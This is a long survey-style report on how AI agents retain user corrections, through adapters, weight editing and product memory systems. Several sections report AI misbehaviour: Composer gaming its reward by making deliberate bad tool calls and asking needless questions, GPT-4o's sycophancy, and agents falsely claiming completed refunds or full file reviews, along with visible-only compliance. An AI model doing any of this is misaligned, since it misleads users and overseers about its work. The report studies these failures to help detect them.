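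Limiting the library to three adapters for all 165 GAIA tasks still raised success from 36.4% to 52.7%, almost as much as training one for every failure. Three adapters can't hold a specific repair for each of a hundred failures, so much of what they encode is probably general, such as how to finish within the allowed number of steps. The result is encouraging for corrections to an agent's working habits but is little evidence about specific corrections such as the pnpm one. An operator who changes models can keep a text file of lessons but has to retrain the adapters, because they work only with the model they were trained for.

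### One adapter, trained every night

An operator who keeps updating one adapter doesn't need a router, but each update can damage what earlier ones taught. The half-lives of one or two training tasks under plain fine-tuning suggest that the damage can happen quickly. Kongsilp tested what happens over weeks and months when an agent learns from its own daily work.

The experiments simulated 127 "lives" of up to a year, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, the agent attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted in words. A judge, which could be the agent's own model, selected the attempts worth learning from. Overnight, the system trained a LoRA on those attempts and on a sample of recent ones, and the agent used that LoRA the next day.

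Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After a complaint such as "I said size 9", the agent retried once with the complaint as a hint. If the judge accepted the retry, the system trained the model to produce it without the hint and to prefer it over the failed attempt. This works only if the judge evaluates retries correctly.

The agent's average score on unfamiliar shopping tasks started at about 13 out of 100:

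| Who decided what to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 45 | 23 |

An agent that learned nothing scored 14 on day 14. After one week, an agent that judged its own work did almost as well as one that knew the true outcome, so a short trial would have been badly misleading. In a longer experiment, agents that judged themselves using the user's words peaked at about 52 in the first week and averaged 5 after a year. An agent trained on true outcomes ended the year at 61.

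The decline didn't happen only because new training overwrote old training. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including one that froze the existing adapters and added a new one every two days. All four reached 46–53 by day 7 and fell to 26–38 by day 14.

#### Politeness as a training signal

Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction and never changed during a life. The judge's second version scored courtesy as approval. It gave its top score to a user who wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left after the agent had bought nothing. Three of five agents learned from such reactions on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3, and never recovered.

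A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five agents scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the scores of agents trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to 9–22, although failed attempts made up only 2–10% of their lessons. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the agents trained on true outcomes. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but in another experiment, agents with even fewer kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause.

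Across 97 lives, agents with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (Spearman ρ = −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed agent produces only failures to learn from. The correlation was −0.61 without the lives judged by the true outcome.

The first night gives better evidence because all the agents started at about the same level. Of 20 agents trained on users' reactions, seven were trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. All but one of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and that one never learned anything. Each agent had so few training examples that night that a single bad one could make up most of its training.

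#### When the user can't see the result

In the shop, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the customer can't see the database that holds the result. In about 80% of the τ²-bench conversations that the agents learned from, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. For example, a customer who had asked to cancel all upcoming flights said that everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the request.

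The judge had read these reactions correctly. The customers were satisfied because they didn't know what had happened. After 30 days, the 1.7B agents' success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. A user who doesn't see which package manager the agent ran is in the same position, and may well thank the agent for a working date picker that came with a second version record.

Training on true outcomes also lowered overall success, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often. Success on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, while success on telecom tasks, which the agents never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three lives and the tests were small, but the result is a reason to test skills that the new lessons don't cover.

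#### How far results from small models carry

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to the much larger models in most deployed agents. The WebShop agents learned little except to finish the purchase. They bought something on 19% of the test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but the quality of what they bought barely changed. Agents that "collapsed" had stopped buying. A capable agent already finishes most tasks, so it has less to gain from learning to finish them, and one bad example may be less likely to disrupt its behavior.

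A larger model may also judge its own work better. In the experiments, every new adapter went into use the next morning, whatever its test score, but an operator could reject any update that lowers performance on a fixed set of tasks. This should catch a sudden collapse and might limit a slow decline.

Models that read politeness better would solve only part of the problem. A 32-billion-parameter model that Kongsilp used to label reactions mistook about half of the politely unhappy ones for approval, and today's best models would presumably do better. But no model can learn from a user's thanks whether a database entry is correct, so training on reactions needs some other check wherever users can't inspect the result. Explicit corrections are safer in this respect because the user has normally seen something wrong, but they can still be mistaken.

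### Keeping a trained change within its scope

A single message can contain changes that should apply always, sometimes or never again. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built a system called SLIFT that separates them before training. Suppose a user responds to an explanation by correcting a fact, pointing out that it is over the length limit, suggesting an analogy from the kitchen and asking for an unrelated poem. The model splits the message into these four parts and compares each with the original task:

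- The corrected fact and the length limit are a **Fix**, because every fully valid answer has to satisfy them.
- The analogy is a **Spec**, an optional refinement that an answer could leave out and still be valid.
- The poem is **Null**, because it offers no way to improve this answer.

SLIFT trains one adapter on the Fixes so that they become default behavior. It takes responses from old conversations and, at each word, calculates what the original model would be likely to write next with the Fix in view. The adapter learns to make similar predictions without seeing the Fix. The training minimizes

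KL(adapter ‖ original with the Fix) + λ · KL(adapter ‖ original without it),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term discourages changes that have nothing to do with the Fix, and λ determines how strongly.

A second adapter handles the optional refinements. It reads the task and the first adapter's draft, then either keeps the draft or writes a short instruction for improving it. Its training examples include many drafts that it should leave alone.

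Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on new requests from MemoryBench, a benchmark of learning from simulated feedback. With Ministral3-14B, the average score rose from 49.8 to 51.4 with the first adapter alone and to 53.2 with both. Training a single adapter on both the Fixes and the optional refinements gave 51.1, slightly worse than training on the Fixes alone.

The examples of when to do nothing mattered even more. Without them, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, fell from 69.7% to 57.6% in models trained on real users' feedback. The second adapter changed fewer than one in five answers on every test when these examples were included. An operator who trains a correction into a model should include cases where the correction doesn't apply, such as installs in the user's npm repositories.

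SLIFT sets a correction's scope according to what the task required, but this doesn't determine whose tasks should change. In a pnpm repository, every valid answer may have to use pnpm, which would make the correction a Fix. If the training examples don't identify the repository, the adapter could learn to use pnpm everywhere. The operator would still need to name the repository in the examples or keep a separate adapter for it.

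Real feedback was also much less informative than simulated feedback. Feedback was fully usable, meaning that it was relevant, specific and actionable and identified the problem, for 97.0% of tasks in the MemoryBench training data but only 50.4% of conversations with real users. Training Ministral with SLIFT on those conversations improved its answers to new user requests by only about one percentage point on the main measure. None of these tests followed a single correction over time, and the longest sequence had two rounds of updates, so they are stronger evidence that SLIFT can separate kinds of feedback than that its changes last.

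### Editing one fact in the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights through many small steps. Direct editing tries to find where a model stores one fact and replace it. The best-known early method is ROME, published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. ROME treats a layer of the model as a lookup table, a matrix W that turns a pattern k, which represents the subject of the fact, into an output Wk that helps produce the answer. It calculates a new output v* that would produce the corrected answer, then changes the matrix to

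W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The new matrix maps k to exactly v*. Including C, which summarizes the patterns that ordinary text produces, minimizes the disturbance to other facts. MEMIT, the same group's next method, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

The training data for an edit is usually just a subject, a relation and a new value. The pnpm correction could become "the booking app's repository", "package manager" and "pnpm". This format can't express a procedure such as "ask me before you deploy". A model that can state the repository's package manager may also still type `npm install`.

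#### Edits in ordinary questions

Early tests found that edits worked about 96% of the time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits by having models answer questions in the normal way, and found an average success rate of 38.5% for six methods on Llama 2 7B. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and MEMIT 55.2%. Two newer methods, GRACE and WISE, succeeded 1.2% and 21.6% of the time, although the older tests had rated both as nearly perfect.

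Much of the gap came from how the older tests were run. They fed the model the correct answer word by word while it was answering, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model would have added. One edited model gave the right name for the first Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating it. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". With Llama 3 8B, ending the answer where the model stopped, instead of at the correct answer's length, lowered ROME's success from 78.3% to 55.6%.

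#### Related facts

Even a successful edit may not change the conclusions that depend on it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes models that correctly name a new prime minister after an edit but don't use the new name when asked which party the prime minister belongs to. An edit about pnpm could similarly leave npm commands throughout the model's knowledge of the release steps, where they would be harder to find than in a memory store, which someone can search.

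Deeper changes to the weights can help a correction reach more related questions, but they can also damage the model. *CRANE* (2026) tested models that accept images and text and reason step by step before answering. Fine-tuning and LoRA made new facts carry over to other questions but destroyed the format of the models' reasoning. Methods that left the models' own weights unchanged avoided this damage, but the new facts didn't carry over.

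#### Hundreds or thousands of edits

Corrections arrive one at a time, which is the hardest case for many editing methods. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT correctly answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions. A restricted form of fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5% over three models, but it left at most a fifth of the answers to unrelated questions intact, and almost none in Llama 3 8B. MEMIT did better when it inserted all the facts in one batch, but a user who corrects an agent once a week can't do that. When edits were made one at a time, later ones disrupted earlier ones within the first hundred edits.

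Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. The internal signals in a layer vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. They measure the effect of an edit along direction k as

R = √n · |c| / σ,

where c is the size of the change, n is the number of text samples and σ/√n is the typical size of the signal in that direction. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction had about 128 million times the σ of the weakest. A change that is negligible along the first can swamp the signal along the second, and later layers can then pass the distortion on. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so the argument shows how a small edit could do wide damage without predicting how much.

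Newer methods suggest that collapse is avoidable:

- *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that when an editor makes successive edits add up to what one batch would have produced, a model keeps its language understanding and fairly stable weights through 10,000 edits. Methods that only limit drift from earlier edits can still deteriorate after a few thousand.
- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, stayed close to the unedited model on general language tasks throughout a long series of edits, while several older methods declined sharply.
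- *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and shows examples of both early and recent edits that still worked after 20,000.

These results weaken the case that editing must eventually ruin a model. But the 10,000-edit test measured language understanding by having the model judge whether film reviews are positive, and the *HiEdit* examples are selected cases. An operator would still need to know whether the model can plan, call tools and write working code after the edits.

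#### Fine-tuning after an edit

Training an edited model further for an unrelated purpose can erase the edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of models, methods and settings and found that, in general, many edits disappeared. In one of the larger drops, Llama 2 received 1,000 edits with a method called AlphaEdit, and their success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after LoRA training on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

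The loss depended on the method and the number of edits. When MEMIT had made 100 edits to GPT-J, an older model, LoRA training lowered their success rate from 99.1% to 88.8%. With 10,000 edits, the rate fell from 96.6% to 66.5%. In a few cases, fine-tuning left success unchanged or raised it slightly. AlphaEdit makes its changes in directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use, to protect that knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suspect this also makes its edits fragile, because later training can overwrite those directions without penalty.

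These were small models from several years ago, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. As a precaution that takes little effort, operators should still do any planned fine-tuning before inserting edits, and test the old corrections again each time the weights change. Moving to a new model removes every edit.

For facts, a text record is usually the better choice. Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with a simple system that looks up the new fact and gives it to the model. In every condition they tested, the lookup did better than all the weight-editing methods. The repository's package manager is the kind of fact that suits a text record, because it is short, it applies in one place, and the team may change it again next year.

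## Timing in deployed assistants and coding agents

The company that runs a commercial assistant decides for its users whether to use a text note, a reranker or an adapter. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub publish how their assistants remember things, and the company behind the coding agent Cursor has described how it retrains a model on users' reactions. The times these companies state are only lower bounds on correction latency, since an agent may fail to apply a correction it already has.

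### Claude: the next conversation or the next day

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves what it learns during a conversation as separate topics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can read, edit and delete these topics in the settings, or ask for a change in a chat, and the change applies from the next conversation on. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The next conversation has the new date even if the user never said "remember this". If Claude saves the correction, the stated delay is therefore one conversation. A conversation already open in another window may still use the old date.

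An older version, which Anthropic still documents for Enterprise plans, summarizes the user's conversations and updates the summary every 24 hours. If the user mentions the new deadline only in passing, it isn't added until the next update, but telling Claude to remember it changes the summary immediately, so the deadline is available in the next conversation.

With a daily update, a user who starts six sessions a day may go through up to six of them before a correction takes effect. If the correction is equally likely to come at any time between updates, the average wait is 12 hours, or about three sessions. The delay causes mistakes only in sessions where the correction is relevant. If the corrected deadline matters in one session out of three, the user would run into the old date about once on average.

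The older version removes a deleted conversation's contents from the summary within 24 hours, while the current version keeps memories even after the conversations they came from are deleted. This preserves a good correction when the user clears out old chats, but a user who deletes a chat to get rid of a mistaken claim has to delete the topic too. Summaries in the earlier experiments similarly remained after the messages behind them were gone. Editing a topic doesn't change the old conversations, which Claude can search on paid plans, so the old deadline could resurface.

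Some settings prevent Claude from saving a correction. Claude doesn't save memories from incognito chats or from conversations held while memory was paused, even if the user later turns memory back on. By default, it also doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, so "I can't eat gluten" may last only for the session unless the user changes a setting. Claude shows a notice the first time this happens. Each project has its own memory, so a correction saved in one may not be available for a later task elsewhere. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, shares the chat memory when it runs in the cloud but uses no memory when it runs on the user's computer.

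A correction saved in Claude's memory can be lost even if the user never deletes it. If the owner of a Team or Enterprise account turns memory off, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories. The audit log records the owner's action but not members' edits to their own memories, so it can't be used to find out when someone made a correction. Product updates could also cause saved corrections to be lost. Anthropic introduced editable topics on August 25, 2026, according to its *Release notes*, and let users export their old memory until September 9 in case Claude had forgotten something in the move.

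### ChatGPT: one fact in several places

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. If a user moves from Seattle to Austin, all of these sources may still contain the old city. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that deleting the memory doesn't remove the fact from past chats. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from every source, including archived chats.

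OpenAI doesn't state how long a correction takes, only that deletions and memory updates "can take time" to propagate. It may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and when a user turns off the feature that learns from past chats, it schedules what it has learned for deletion within 30 days. Both limits concern deletion and don't indicate how long an outdated fact will keep appearing in answers. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a shorter limit for a similar case. Once a user has deleted every chat that mentioned a fact, Microsoft removes it from the details drawn from chat history within seven days.

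ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control reduces future references to a piece of information, but it doesn't remove the source or supply the correct information. A user who applies it to Seattle, for example, still hasn't told ChatGPT that the correct city is Austin. The control is useful for topics the user is tired of hearing about. To correct a wrong fact, it is better to enter the right one in the memory summary or edit the saved memory.

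A correction can fade even if nobody deletes it, because what ChatGPT takes from past chats changes as the system updates what it treats as useful. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, so an explicit "remember that I live in Austin" is safer than a passing remark. An old fact can also come back if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again. ChatGPT may then create new memories from chats still in the history, including one about the user's old home in Seattle.

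ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources it used below an answer, which can help a user find where an outdated detail came from. Both this list and the memory summary may be incomplete, so a summary that no longer mentions Seattle is weak evidence that the fact is gone. A better test would be to start a new chat, make a request such as "suggest something for Saturday", and see whether the answer still relies on Seattle.

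Outages can undo corrections too. During one incident, OpenAI at first recovered memories for only some affected users and warned that people who had created memories during the outage might still see gaps. It later reported a full recovery.

#### Does the memory stay current?

The original ChatGPT memory, from April 2024, saved information only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many conversations and updates the memory without a request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a more capable version in 2026 that no longer needs the separate list of saved memories. If a user plans a trip to Singapore for July, the system is supposed to update the memory after July to show that the trip has happened.

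The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports OpenAI's tests of the successive systems on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% with the 2024 system to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1%.

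These are large improvements, but the 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests and about a quarter of the tests of staying current. The tests of staying current use prompts where the passage of time changes the right answer, such as when a trip has ended. The user hasn't corrected anything in these cases, and an explicit "I'm back home" should be easier to handle. The scores also don't measure how long ChatGPT keeps following a preference, or how soon after a conversation the background process runs.

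### GitHub Copilot: checking a memory before using it

Notes about code can go out of date whenever someone edits a file, and they can be right on one branch (a parallel version of the code) and wrong on another. GitHub's engineers considered a background service that would clean up Copilot's memories but expected it to be complex and expensive. Instead, as GitHub explains in an engineering post, Copilot checks each repository memory at the moment of use:

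1. When an agent learns something likely to matter later, it stores the fact with a reason and citations, which are the files and line numbers that support it.
2. At the start of a later session, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt.
3. Before applying a memory, the agent reads the cited lines on the current branch.
4. If the code contradicts the memory, or the citation leads nowhere, the instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date.

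The pnpm correction suits this design well. If the team later goes back to npm and deletes the pnpm version record that the memory cites, the next agent will find that the record is missing, so nobody has to remember to remove the note.

Differences between branches can still cause trouble. On an old release branch from before the switch, the check would correctly reject the pnpm memory. If the agent then stored a "corrected" memory about npm, it would have to reject that one in later sessions on the main branch.

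GitHub tested the check by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. The agents consistently found the contradictions and replaced the memories. These cases were probably easier than ones where the citation seems to support the false memory. For example, the memory "this repository uses npm" could cite an npm lockfile that someone forgot to delete.

In another test, GitHub filled the store with memories from abandoned branches. Memory still raised the precision of Copilot's code reviews (the share of reported problems that are real) by 3% and their recall (the share of real problems reported) by 4%.

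GitHub also ran randomized comparisons, in which developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For code review comments, positive feedback was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001). They show that memory is useful overall but don't isolate the effect of corrections, since the agents also store many facts they find in the code, and developers may merge changes that ignore earlier corrections.

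Personal preferences don't get the same protection. Their citations may be quotations from the user, and Copilot has to judge whether the preference still applies. GitHub also ties each preference to the organization that is paying for the user's access when the preference is saved, so one saved under an employer's license won't load after the user switches to another license.

Since May 2026, when a user asks Copilot to forget something, it directs them to the right settings page and, where possible, votes against the memory, but doesn't delete it, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Only people with administrative access can delete a repository fact, and deleting it removes it for everyone. Other contributors with write access can have the agent vote against the old fact and store a replacement. Administrators can also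 switch memory off for a repository. Copilot then stops reading the stored facts but keeps them, so it could use outdated ones again if someone switches memory back on.

#### What a 28-day limit does to rare corrections

When GitHub opened the feature to the public in January 2026, it said memories would expire after 28 days. The current rule deletes only entries that go unused for that long, so it can still delete a correct note that the agent rarely needs.

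Suppose occasions for using a note arrive at random, *m* days apart on average, and each use resets the note's 28-day timer. The chance that the note survives until the next occasion is 1 − e^(−28/m).

| Average time between occasions | Note survives to the next occasion | Note survives to the fifth occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | 91% |
| 14 days | 86% | 48% |
| 28 days | 63% | 10% |
| 90 days | 27% | 0.1% |

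These figures are somewhat optimistic for notes that are used often, since GitHub says only that use "may" reset the timer. They are far too optimistic for notes used on a fixed quarterly schedule, which would never survive until their next use. On the persistence curve, this is an agent that loses corrections, so someone has to restore them.

An agent can rediscover the package manager from the version record, so losing the pnpm correction matters less than losing a rule that the code doesn't contain, such as "tell the finance team before you run the year-end export".

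A time limit keeps the store small and removes outdated preferences that nobody has noticed. But the citation check already screens out many outdated repository facts, so a longer limit for those would probably do little harm. Microsoft advises teams to keep reviewed requirements in project documentation or instruction files under version control. A rare but important correction belongs there, because the 28-day rule doesn't apply to those files.

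### Composer: new weights every five hours

Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on how people react to it. The current version is Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the Cursor product became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept the software around the model.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the earlier Composer 1.5 was trained on users' reactions. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high score, or reward. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor deploys the new version, or checkpoint, if it shows no significant drop on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours,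 so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. This is slower than the eight minutes that one adapter took in the Self-Direction experiments, but a checkpoint can change the model for a whole population of users.

In a test with real users, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, a dissatisfaction rate of 10% would fall to about 9.7%, or about three fewer dissatisfied messages per thousand responses. That would be worthwhile across a large product, but an individual user wouldn't notice it.

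#### Why one user's correction may have no effect

A model can have a new checkpoint by the evening without having learned what one user told it that morning. Two billion tokens would hold 100,000 interactions of 20,000 tokens each, and the pnpm remark would be part of one of them. Jackson and colleagues note that the training signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

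Converting the complaint into a score also loses the instruction to use pnpm, and other users may want the opposite. Suppose 70 of 100 teams use pnpm and 30 use npm, and the model can't tell from the context which one a team uses. Choosing pnpm more often for all teams would earn the most reward, but the 30 npm teams would then see more of the mistake they had complained about. Pre-release tests wouldn't catch this because they measure general declines in performance.

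Long tasks further weaken the effect of a correction. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor acknowledges that one error among hundreds of tool calls has little effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the error, calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model toward those probabilities for that turn alone. This is closer to how a correction should work, because the hint identifies both the mistake and the better choice. But Cursor used the method during its own training run, on behaviors such as coding style and communication, and users have no way to submit such hints.

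For now, a Cursor user who wants pnpm in one repository is better off writing that in an instruction file. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would reduce conflicts between users' preferences but still average them across the organization.

#### Two ways Composer gamed the reward

Training on reactions can also teach a model to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

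Composer's developers at first discarded any training example in which the model made an incorrect tool call. Since a discarded example could never lower its reward, Composer learned to make incorrect tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Composer's developers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Asking is often the right response to an unclear correction, so this behavior could easily have looked like an improvement.

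Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people judge the results, because users who want to get something done will object. This is partly true, but monitoring caught the excessive questions, and users can object only to what they notice, as Kongsilp's customer-service simulations showed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025: when users liked the wrong thing

The best-known failure of aggregate feedback is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and after the update it became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

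According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

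OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results. The trial shared a weakness with the training, since both depended partly on whether users liked the answers.

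The repair shows that changing context is faster than changing weights. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. A rollback also removes whatever else an update taught the model, so users would have lost any real improvement the update had made in response to earlier complaints.

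### The channels compared

The delays below are for corrections that the system recognized and saved. Copilot's delays follow from its loading memories when a session starts.

| Channel | Stated delay | Who is affected | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, current memory | Next conversation | One user, in chat and cloud Cowork, or within one project | The user edits, deletes, pauses or resets the memory, or an account owner turns it off |
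| Claude, older Enterprise version | Next conversation after an explicit edit, otherwise up to 24 hours (up to six sessions at six a day) | One user | Any of the above, or deletion of the source chat |
| ChatGPT, saved memory | No figure; updates "can take time" | One user | The user edits or deletes the memory, or turns saved memories off |
| ChatGPT, memory drawn from past chats | No figure; updates "can take time" | One user | A later background update changes or drops it, or the user turns the feature off |
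| Copilot, repository fact | Next session | Everyone who uses Copilot Memory in the repository | A failed citation check, 28 days without use, deletion by an administrator, or the repository's off switch |
| Copilot, personal preference | Next session | One user, across repositories under the same license | 28 days without use, deletion by the user or an administrator, or a change of license |
| Composer, training on reactions | A new checkpoint as often as every five hours, with no promise for any single correction | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | A later checkpoint or a rollback |

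## Detecting corrections that silently fail, and what such failures mean

Users often can't tell whether an agent has saved a correction. An agent told to use pnpm can apologize in the same words whether it saved nothing or will use pnpm from then on.

### Four kinds of silent failure

| What happens | What the user can notice | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing written:** the agent replies "noted" but saves nothing | No new entry in the memory file or settings | Open the memory right after the correction, then give the agent a relevant task in a new session |
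| **Stored but unused:** the agent saves the note but never follows it | The note is there, and the agent still runs npm | Give the agent a relevant task and check the log to see whether the note reached the model |
| **Relapse:** the agent uses pnpm for a few weeks, then goes back to npm | The user types the same correction again after a quiet period | Repeat a task the agent used to pass, especially after a memory rewrite or a change of model |
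| **Visible compliance only:** the agent uses pnpm in the commands it shows and npm elsewhere | An npm version record that nobody remembers creating | Inspect results the user doesn't normally see, such as background jobs and changed files |

Each failure needs a different repair. Saving the note again, for example, won't close the access–compliance gap that Zhou and colleagues measured.

An agent may follow a correction only in the work a user sees, without any intent to deceive. For example, a coding agent may give part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent, whose context lacks the note containing the correction. Training on users' reactions could have a similar effect, because users react only to what they see.

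### Why "noted" is weak evidence

There seems to be no published figure for how often agents acknowledge a correction without saving it. But agents often report other work they haven't done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Agents failed the task in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures, the agent told the customer it had completed an action, such as a refund, when the records showed it hadn't. That is 36% of the failures and 6% of all the conversations.

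These false reports made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so checking may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to let users see what an agent has saved.

Coding agents also misreport whether they followed instructions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing files. All the files fit in the models' context windows, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the missed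 files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

The instruction "Read every file" is similar to a correction about procedure, so an agent's statement that it followed a correction shouldn't count as proof that it did. Smyth and colleagues didn't vary whether anyone was watching, so their results don't show that agents comply more when observed.

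False confirmations, where an agent says "noted" but hasn't saved the correction, are easier to prevent than most of these failures. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that announces a save only after the memory store has confirmed it. Any product with a memory store could do the same.

### How agents age

A check right after a correction can't detect a later relapse. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call the decline in an agent's reliability after deployment "aging". An agent can age even if its weights never change, because its memory keeps growing or the agent keeps rewriting it.

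Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, simulates a user's history with an assistant in six settings, including research, software planning and everyday life. In the main experiments, each history had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. The user stated a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and the researchers asked about them at ten points between session 8 and session 50. Other details, such as which coworking space the user rented, changed over time. The researchers tested ten memory systems, using 18 histories for most combinations of system and model. A strong model that could read the whole history answered 99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of them were answerable.

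The table shows results for six of the systems, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with the newer GPT-6 Luna. In each case, the same model maintained the memory, where the system needed one, and answered the questions.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | Changed details answered with an outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% → 0% | 37 → 37 points | 57% → 54% |
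| Notes the agent manages itself | 76% → 9% | 17 → 3 points | 50% → 6% |
| A summary the agent keeps condensing | 88% → 97% | 16 → 17 points | 19% → 4% |
| MemoryOS | 0% → 0% | 35 → 22 points | 87% → 85% |
| Mem0 | 10% → 8% | 29 → 18 points | 87% → 35% |
| SimpleMem | 8% → 0% | 29 → 11 points | 43% → 9% |

A better model helped most where the model wrote the notes. It helped little with search over raw conversations, because a model can't use a passage that the search didn't return. Among systems that keep everything, aging comes from competition between similar entries. In one history, the user gives a library membership number in session 1, and later mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's. As such entries accumulated, GPT-4o-mini rarely answered that it didn't know and increasingly gave someone else's value. The instructions asked for only a name or number, which discouraged answers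 that expressed doubt.

The condensed summary is the most worrying case for corrections. It kept up with details that changed repeatedly, but with GPT-6 Luna it lost 97% of the facts the user had stated once. A correction like "we're on pnpm here" is usually stated once, so it is more like the facts that were lost. This comparison is an inference, because AgingBench tests facts about the user, not rules for the agent's behavior.

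#### After a change of model

Zhu and colleagues measured memory compression as a gradual loss over many sessions. The only sudden event they tested was a change of model. At session 30, a different model took over maintaining the memory, while the model that answered questions stayed the same. They then compared the facts left at session 50 with those left in a matching run without the change.

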